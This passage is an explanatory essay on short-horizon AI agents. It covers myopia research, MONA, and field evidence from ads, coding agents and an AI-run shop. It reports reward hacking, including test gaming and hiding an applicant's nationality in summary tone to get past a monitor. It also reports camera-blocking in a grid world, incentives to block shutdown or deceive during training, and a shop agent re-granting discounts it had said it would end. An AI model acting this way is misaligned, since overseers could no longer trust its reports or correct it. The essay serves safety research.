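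The middle row of Rehm's table comes closest to testing whether a group can plan ahead together. In those runs, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 32.5 units a round, so the group has to save fish in the early rounds to feed everyone later. Groups failed in 38 of 40 runs, with or without laws. But the total supply exactly matched what five agents needed, so even a group that foresaw the shortage could fail because of one careless round.

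## Agents made short-sighted on purpose

Some AI safety researchers want agents to have short horizons, because an agent that gains nothing from later outcomes has less reason to prepare for them. Small experiments support part of this idea. But training an agent on immediate reward doesn't guarantee that it ignores the future. A short-sighted agent can also do a long task well only if someone or something else supplies the foresight.

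### Why a short horizon might be safer

Suppose an agent can block its own shutdown by giving up 5 units of reward now, and would then earn 1 at every later step. Those later rewards are worth γ/(1−γ) to an agent with discount factor γ, which is 99 at γ = 0.99 and nothing at γ = 0. The agent gains from blocking the shutdown only if γ is above about 0.83. The same reasoning applies to money or computer access that an agent could gather now and use later. Setting a deadline is a simple way to remove the incentive. For example, a trading agent could earn reward for the money in an account at the end of the day, and nothing for anything that happens afterwards.

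*Open Problems with Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, considers the extreme case of γ = 0. Xu and Hubinger worry mainly about deception, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. They describe this as giving up reward now for more later. In their test case, an agent can press a button to gain 1 in the current run of the task and lose 10 in the next run. The agent presses it only if γ is below 0.1, and Xu and Hubinger want an agent that always presses. Pressing is a mistake by the standards of the machine example, but the patience that leads an agent to service a machine could also lead it to hide its aims until it no longer benefits from hiding them.

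*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes ruling out all forward planning to prevent deception, explaining that nobody has defined deception precisely enough to forbid it alone. Forward planning is a larger and simpler class of behaviour that includes most deception, since hiding one's aims well usually takes planning.

### What a short horizon leaves open

An agent can still benefit from a harmful act within a short horizon. The trading agent could steal money by the evening, and a more capable agent could do more damage in the same day, so a horizon that is safe for one system may be too long for its successor. Short horizons also cause ordinary waste. A fishery owner who looks only one year ahead takes all the fish, even with no intent to deceive anyone.

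An agent rewarded for a person's approval has an immediate reason to manipulate that person. Xu and Hubinger discuss shielding the person's judgement from the effects of the action, but the person has to learn something about an action to judge it. For example, an agent might plan to write a novel full of propaganda for AI. A person who reads the novel to judge it may come to agree with it, but without reading it they can't predict its effects well. If they reject any plan whose effects they can't predict, the agent can do only simple things with obvious benefits.

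Useful work often needs long plans, so an agent with too short a planning horizon can't compete with other systems, but too long a horizon may lead it to deceive. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* adds that nobody knows how to estimate the right horizon.

Even an agent that cares only about the present may act as if it cared about the future. In one of Xu and Hubinger's examples, the agent at the button believes that its earlier selves reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, they presumably did too, so it gains 1 but loses 10 because of their press, and ends up with −9. If it refrains, they presumably did too, and it ends up with 0. Uncertainty about what step it is can have a similar effect. Suppose that pressing takes 10 from every agent that acts after step 1,000. An agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being one of them will refrain for its own immediate benefit. An agent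 could also have the goal of not pressing the button.

LCDT, the decision theory in the post's title, is meant to block such reasoning. An LCDT agent assumes that its action can't influence any decision by another agent or by its own future self. In one test, the agent doesn't know whether it is in training or in use. Misbehaving in training gains 1 and ends the run, while misbehaving in use gains 4. An ordinary agent may behave well for a while in the hope of reaching the 4. The LCDT agent assumes that nothing it does in training makes a difference, so it considers only the case where it is in use, and as a result it always misbehaves. The developers want this result because they can then catch the problem during training.

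LCDT greatly limits how an agent can work with people. An LCDT agent would have no reason to ask a person to open a door, because it assumes that asking can't affect what the person does. The safeguard against deception also depends on the agent recognising people as agents. If it modelled a person as a collection of mechanical parts, it could again see a benefit in deceiving them.

### When short-term training rewards patience

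A developer who sets γ to 0 may still get an agent that invests in the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on its current action and its previous one:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
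| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step, so it increases the total discounted reward only if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. The researchers trained agents at γ = 0 and counted defection as the right answer, because it showed that the agent was ignoring future reward.

Agents trained with a plain learning method nearly always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%. Large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when replacements were frequent. Every learner still had γ = 0, but the copying favoured cooperators because a learner that keeps cooperating scores 0 per step, while one that keeps defecting scores −0.5.

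Another common method, Q-learning, sometimes failed without any copying. It keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. At γ = 0, with occasional random actions, 10 of 30 runs ended with the agent cooperating most of the time. The agent tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly saw cooperation earn 0 and defection earn −0.5, and it credited its current action with a reward that its previous action had largely determined. The agent always learned to defect unless it was given a particular kind of starting point, which included one invented memory of a bad result from defecting.

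Krueger and colleagues found a remedy that worked well in these games. They moved the learners between copies of the game, so that the benefit of a learner's cooperation went to the next learner in that copy. Cooperation then fell nearly to the level of plain learning in most conditions, although it still reached 20% in some small populations with frequent replacements.

The remedy, moving recommenders between audiences, failed in a simulated news service. A recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can earn more by learning what readers like or by making them more predictable. In the simulation, showing an article increased readers' interest in similar ones, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training but also changed readers faster. Above 60% accuracy, it changed readers more than ordinary training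 did at the same accuracy. Moving recommenders between audiences didn't noticeably reduce this change, and the researchers suggest that the method doesn't suit audiences that have grown different from each other.

These environments are tiny, so we can infer little about large AI systems from the failure rates. But the same mechanism can operate wherever someone chooses between agents by results that take time to appear. A firm might run several versions of a one-day trading agent, starting a new copy of each every morning, and keep the version that earned the most over the year. The firm could end up selecting agents that set up profitable trades for the next day's copy, even though no agent was ever rewarded for the next day's profits.

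### Leaving foresight to an overseer

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which keeps the short horizon in training but adds an overseer's foresight. After each action, the overseer scores both the immediate result and how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. Training then makes the action more or less likely based on that score alone, so rewards from later actions don't change the credit for earlier ones.

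The agent therefore learns to maximise

immediate reward + approval,

while ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the immediate reward plus all later rewards. Approval does the job of a terminal value, such as the 190 that leads a one-step planner to service the machine after two runs. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval always equals the true long-run value under the best policy, the method produces an optimal policy. If approval equals the long-run value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

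MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. It specifically targets hacks that need at least two steps, where an early action earns little by itself but sets up a later gain. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, but MONA is meant for hacks that nobody notices. If the overseer sees no value in the first step of a hack, the agent has no incentive to take it, even if it knows how the hack works.

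### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first two, both methods used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and received the same scores for each step. Only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

In the first environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that were too easy, and then poor code that passed them. MONA's models earned less measured reward but did better on separate tests that they had not written. This result held over ten repetitions on a set of 1,149 problems. The researchers had to instruct the model to program badly at first, because it was already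 too good to show much improvement.

In the second environment, the model wrote a summary of each loan application, and a monitor penalised any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The model then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only that summary. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision always matched nationality, but matched whether income exceeded expenses only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

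MONA's models scored about 0.4, and the ordinary ones scored higher. The monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both. The ordinary models had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, a Welsh teacher and an English teacher had identical finances, with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The Welsh teacher's summary praised a low debt-to-income ratio, while the English teacher's warned of very little spare income. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary models' scores dropped sharply and MONA's barely changed.

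The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with a hole and two boxes. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to score only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With perfect approval, an agent with a one-step horizon pushed in one box as intended, while agents with longer horizons increasingly blocked the camera. When the approval was noisy, one step was often too short to complete the task, but a somewhat longer horizon could let the agent complete it without blocking the camera. Longer horizons were also safe when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera.

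The grid test also helps explain why MONA works. An agent might avoid a hack only because it never tries it. The researchers therefore started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the habit. Agents given ordinary training from scratch learned to block the camera in two of three runs.

These results show that MONA can remove a hack that the overseer's scores do not penalise. They are weaker evidence about long tasks. The language models took only two steps per task, and in the grid the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already did the task correctly.

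### What MONA can't prevent

MONA does not protect against a hack that fits into one step. In the programming environment, the model could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge. They expect this to be a severe restriction for systems far more capable than people, and they don't know how small the steps would have to be.

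The overseer also must not judge actions by their results. In a variation of the loan test, a fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the approval for the summary depended on how well that decision scored. The hack came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the copy. A prediction market could have the same problem. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the traders liked it.

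Even a perfectly trained agent might take an action that sets up a hack because that action scores well for another reason. A model may also have acquired aims elsewhere in its training that lead it to hack without any reward for doing so. A shorter horizon can sometimes increase the return. Farquhar and colleagues describe a small task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

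MONA lowers an agent's performance when the overseer doesn't understand a good strategy. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. An overseer would probably have given the move a low score, so an agent trained with MONA would hardly have learned it. In Go this would be a loss with no benefit, because the rules define winning exactly. The loss is easier to justify where a high score might come from either a brilliant strategy or a hack. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because hacks were still fairly easy to detect and did limited harm.

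### Replacing the perfect overseer

No real overseer knows the exact long-run value of every action. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval in the grid with approval from a trained model. The model estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour and the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the difference between the two was the approval. The table compares the best result with the original ones, which Heath took from the data that the MONA researchers had released:

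| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

The agent with the learned overseer was safe but nearly useless, possibly because it trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With more training, this agent might have learned to do the task or to block the camera. Most of the settings also had only one run.

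The results therefore don't yet show a trade-off between safety and usefulness. A fair test would train agents with perfect approval and with learned approval for the same, much longer time. The learned overseer also had the advantage of training on examples of hacking, which MONA is supposed to do without. An overseer that had never seen the camera trick might do worse.

### Many limited agents

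In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) propose building AI from many specialised agents, each deliberately limited in what it can see, remember, plan and do. In a company's assistant, for example, no single agent should combine the abilities to read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to outsiders. Together, the agents could have enough ability for a task while each stayed below the level at which it becomes dangerous. The researchers accept that several moderate abilities might be dangerous in combination. They argue for a research programme and report no experiments of their own.

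Its appendices list short-sighted training and planning budgets among the ways to limit an agent. For short-sighted training, they cite Krueger and colleagues, whose results include ways it can fail. Hyland and colleagues also recognise that the same limit can be harmless on a routine task and catastrophic on a long one. They warn that if a system gives an agent too little foresight for its task, the agent may follow "disastrous myopic policies".

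Dividing foresight sensibly requires knowing how much each task needs, but Hyland and colleagues leave open how to estimate this before anyone has solved the task. A short trial can be misleading because a one-step operator makes the best choice in the machine's first two periods, so a two-period trial would suggest that one step of lookahead is enough. The researchers also don't know whether one can limit an agent's planning without the agent using other resources to compensate. For instance, a planner with a small budget could store partial plans in its notes and continue them later.

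One objection is that a system of simple agents may behave in ways nobody can predict. Hyland and colleagues agree, but reply that people can log and read the messages between agents, whereas the internal activity of one large model is hard to interpret. Reading the messages helps only if they reveal what matters. In the loan test, the summaries were in ordinary English and passed the monitor, yet they carried the applicant's nationality. The agents that drained the shared energy reserve exchanged no messages.

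Another objection is that the agent coordinating the others could become the all-powerful system the design was meant to avoid. Hyland and colleagues would restrict coordinators to assigning tasks under transparent rules, have several coordinators check one another, and refer critical decisions to people or certified systems. In some areas, they would also divide coordination among several agents or institutions. Such checks are less useful if the coordinators share training data and make the same mistakes, a problem the researchers acknowledge for groups of agents in general.

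Restricting the coordinator also makes long plans harder. Hyland and colleagues note that a single agent may do better when a task requires keeping everything in view or reasoning through steps in order. Many long tasks are like this because early choices limit later ones. Hyland and colleagues would allow more general agents for such work, which brings back part of the original risk in the tasks that need the most foresight.

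### When the overseer is short-sighted too

In MONA, the agent's policy can be only as far-sighted as the overseer's approval. If the overseer counts only the current period, the agent learns to wreck the machine. The same would happen if the overseer left after period 3 and didn't care what happened next. An agent trained in the ordinary way over all 30 periods could learn the value of servicing from the returns. MONA deliberately removes that source of information, so the overseer has to learn about the danger to the machine in some other way.

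When agents have a daily deadline, whoever sets each day's task has to plan ahead. An owner who hires a new one-day agent each morning and pays it only for that day's output will lose the machine on the third day. The owner can prevent this by ordering a service after every second run, but must know in advance that the machine will otherwise fail, because the agents can't see past their own day.

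In a system of limited agents, a coordinator, a person or a fixed rule must do the same job. Hyland and colleagues want agents to know their own limits and to report when a task is unsafe for them. A one-step operator can't do this from its own calculations, because they rate the third run no worse than the first two.

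## Evidence from systems in use

A system that plans well can still damage its long-term results if the people who run it judge it over too short a period. Suppose the owner of the machine from the first section hires whichever operator earns more in a three-period trial. The owner will hire one who never services the machine and so wrecks it, even if that operator foresaw the damage. An operator who planned further ahead would not solve this problem, because the trial counts only short-term earnings.

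Few studies outside simulations have measured both an early gain and a later loss. The best concern online advertising, and weaker evidence comes from programming and a small shop run by an AI agent.

### Ads that users learn to ignore

A search engine that shows more ads usually earns more that day, but people may learn to ignore the ads. If it shows 20% more ads and the price per click stays the same, the gain disappears once the share of ads that people click has fallen by a sixth.

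*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the researchers measured this learning at Google. An ordinary test compares users who see more ads with users who see the usual number. Running the test for months gives people time to learn, but the immediate effect of the extra ads also varies with the season and with updates to the search engine. Those variations can be larger than the learned effect, and the researchers found them practically impossible to correct for with statistical models.

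They changed the experiment instead. After months of different treatment, both groups saw the same ads for a while. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had seen before. This gave reliable answers, but only after the treatment had ended. To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers added a group that they drew afresh every day from a large pool of users who nearly always saw the usual ads:

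| Group | Ads on earlier days | Ads today |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual number | Usual number |
| New each day | Usual number | More |
| Fixed | More | More |

The fixed group and the daily group see the same thing today, so the difference in their click rates measures the effect of what the fixed group has learned. The difference in click rates between the daily group and the usual group measures the immediate effect.

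The team followed ten changes to the ad system in this way, and each time the click rate moved gradually to a new level. Hohnhold and colleagues report in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) that the direction depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked before. Relevant ads that led to good pages made people more willing to click on later ones. Google recognised users by browser cookies, and people who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual, which could have biased the results. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect such a bias to vary with ad quality.

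As a result, in 2011 Google changed the formula that ranks ads to account for an ad's long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of ads on smartphones by about half over two years, and estimated that its long-term revenue would rise. Gwern (2017), in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, points out a gap in the published evidence for that estimate. Halving the ads halves the revenue unless something else makes up for it, and the published click rates rose by at most 20%. The rest would have had to come from more searches, higher prices per click or something similar, but Google gave no breakdown. The evidence that users learn is much stronger, because it comes directly from comparing randomly chosen groups.

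In this case, people chose the short-term measure. The paper, as Gwern quotes it, calls choosing ads by short-term revenue "the obvious and easy thing to do". It adds that Google previously could not measure the long-term effect and used short-term signs of user satisfaction instead. Looking further ahead would not have helped, because the ranking formula gave later clicks no value. The researchers built a model that predicts the long-term effect from early measurements. This prediction serves as a terminal value. The system can still rank ads one search at a time, but its score includes an estimate of how today's ad affects later clicks.

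### How long a test has to run

The music service Pandora ran a longer experiment, which Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. From 2014 to 2016, it randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to different numbers of ads and kept those assignments fixed for 21 months. By the final month, one extra ad per hour had reduced listening by 2.1%. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, and a one- or two-month test could have measured only a third of it.

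Even the full drop in listening was small compared with the increase in ads. For a typical listener, one more ad per hour was an increase of about 28%, and the total number of ads heard would still be about 25% higher after listening fell. If the extra ads sold at anything like the usual price, a manager could have decided to add them whether looking one month or two years ahead. A short test can therefore badly underestimate a long-term loss without leading to the wrong decision.

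Gains and losses can also take different lengths of time to appear. In a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that the effect on listening took more than a year to settle, while the effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months. The first experiment showed that more ads persuade some listeners to pay for the version without them. A six-month test would measure nearly all the gain in subscriptions but miss part of the loss in listening.

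Delayed costs are not always large. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, applied Google's method to LinkedIn's mobile app. Over three months, the learned effects on clicks and revenue were much smaller than the immediate ones, although most of the learned effects were still growing. More advertising can even attract users. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, ran an experiment with 3.3 million search engine users and found that people preferred the version with more prominent ads.

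A measure can also be too narrow in what it counts. Gwern switched banner ads on a personal website on and off in random two-day blocks for about nine months and measured the site's total traffic. Tests that follow individual visitors would have missed the readers lost when an annoyed visitor didn't share a page. The ads earned about $30 a month and reduced traffic by an estimated 9.7%. Gwern had decided beforehand that the income justified losing at most about 3% of traffic, and so removed the ads.

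### Code that becomes harder to change

A coding agent can finish a feature quickly but leave the program harder to extend. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, looked for this in 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects that had no such file but had the same main programming language and a similar history of activity. They compared the changes in the two groups over the same months, which removes trends that affect all projects alike.

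| Measure | Change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added | Three to five times as many in the first month, no clear gain after the second |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 55% more in the first month, 15% more in the second, no clear gain afterwards |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | 30% more, lasting |
| Complexity of the code | 42% more, lasting |

The increase in warnings came mostly from having more code to check. Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings once the researchers adjusted for program size. Complexity was still about 9% higher than in similar projects, so the code seems to have been more complicated as well as longer.

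In a second analysis, they estimated how much this slows later work. Their coefficients imply that a project adds about 39% less code in the month after its complexity doubles, and about 34% less after its warnings double. (The paper's text gives 64.5% and 50.3%, but these are the increases that would follow from halving complexity or warnings.) By the same calculation, a 42% rise in complexity reduces the code added the following month by about 22%.

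This delayed harm is substantial, but too small to explain why the early gain disappeared. Complexity would have had to more than quadruple to cancel the boost from Cursor. He and colleagues think it likely that many developers tried the tool, became frustrated with it and stopped. In months when developers were still editing the Cursor settings, their projects kept producing code faster, and warnings and complexity also rose more. Much of the gain may therefore have faded because people stopped using the tool, rather than because its earlier work slowed them down.

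Results for newer agents are mixed. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) used a similar design to study agents that submit whole changes by themselves, and found large early gains in speed only in projects with no sign of earlier AI tools. According to *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), the same study also found lasting increases in warnings and complexity. But Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that projects later reversed only 6.1% of the changes submitted by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for changes by people. Code from the five agents in that study was also less likely, overall, to contain signs of poor security. These results are compatible, because a change can be secure and remain in place but still make the next change harder.

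*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents by having them write a program from scratch and then extend their own code several times. It follows a program for longer than most coding tests do, though it is a benchmark and not a system in use. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files and later has to add other programming languages. An agent that wrote rules for Python throughout the program then has much more to rewrite than one that kept them in a separate part.

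The researchers measured erosion, their term for the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already highly complex. It averaged 68% in the agents' programs and 34% in 473 open-source projects. It increased over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the open-source projects. GPT 5.5, the best of 15 models, passed every test at only 14.8% of the steps, and the average cost of a step more than doubled between the first and the last. Some of that increase may have occurred because later features were harder. To separate that effect from the effect of poorly organized code, someone could give the same agent a well-organized program halfway through and compare the cost of finishing.

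These agents saw only the current request, so they couldn't have planned for the specific features that came later. Their basic instructions also asked them to solve the problem, not to make later work easier. Orlanski and colleagues tried adding such a request for three models. A prompt listing bad habits to avoid reduced GPT 5.5's average erosion from 49% to 21%, but the share of steps at which the model passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Asking for a written plan first had a similar effect. Under both prompts the code started cleaner, but on average it deteriorated at about the same rate as without them. The agents could evidently write simpler code when asked, so their basic instructions were part of the problem, but they can't fully explain it because the code still deteriorated when the instructions changed.

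For the Cursor projects, the cause is even less clear, because the data don't show what developers asked for or whether they would have accepted a slower, cleaner solution. A volunteer who wants a working prototype by Sunday may be right to ignore next year's maintenance. He et al. also note that the complexity scores were designed for code written by people. If agents do most of the future maintenance, a complicated program may be easier to change than those scores suggest.

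### Discounts in an AI-run shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

Some of the losses had nothing to do with planning ahead. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without research and sold them for less than they had cost. Even a one-step planner would have refused these sales if it had known the purchase price, because each one lost money immediately. Claudius also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

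The discounts are harder to explain. Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and it offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced it would end the codes. Within days it was offering them again. Looking further ahead would have helped little, because the cost was already clear from the conversation. Claudius may have forgotten its decision, since learning and memory were persistent problems. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the training rewarded pleasing the person in the conversation and gave too little weight to the shop's profits. Each discount may also have encouraged other customers to ask for one, which would have added a delayed cost, but nobody measured that.

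In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shopkeeping agent Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It could always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had better tools for research and for keeping track of customers. Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. It quoted higher prices and longer waits, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. These checks protect the shop without requiring the agent to look ahead.

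Supervision by another AI agent was less successful. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash, which set targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the whole price of a sale, while a discount gave up only part of it. Anthropic concludes that the manager may have done more harm than good, partly because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots.

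The newer models probably helped, but the results can't show how much, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period and customers had grown tired of pressing for deals. Some weaknesses remained. For instance, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that US law forbids such contracts.

### What field records leave out

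Sales figures and code histories show what an agent did, but not which consequences it considered. An agent might give an unwise discount because it doesn't know its costs, because it was trained to please customers, or because its owner counts only the number of sales.

The size of a later harm is hard to determine without an experiment. Goli and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of ads from Pandora's ordinary records, using several standard statistical methods. They estimated that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed that more ads increased them. The comparison projects in the Cursor study offer some protection against such errors, but the adopters still chose when to start. A team might adopt an agent just as it begins a large, complicated feature that would have made the code more complex even without the agent.

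Companies could avoid this problem by keeping a randomly chosen group on the old system for years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes such a group at Facebook, which the company excludes from its many tests to measure the tests' combined long-term effect. A software company could randomly choose which parts of a program its agents may write and record how many hours it takes to change each part later. This would measure any added work directly instead of inferring it from complexity scores.

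To find out why an agent made a choice, researchers would also need a record of what it knew at the time, its instructions, and how its trainers and operators scored it. They could then repeat the decision from the same starting point with one change. For example, they could give Claudius the same discount request and either show it the item's profit margin, tell it that only the year's profit counts, or let it reason for longer. If it refuses once it sees the margin, it probably lacked information. If it refuses only when told that the year's profit counts, the problem was more likely its aim. Researchers would have to run the test many times, because a model can answer the same request differently. The test also can't show how a real customer would have reacted to the refusal, so the shop would still need to try the new policy on some customers and follow them long enough to see whether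 they come back.
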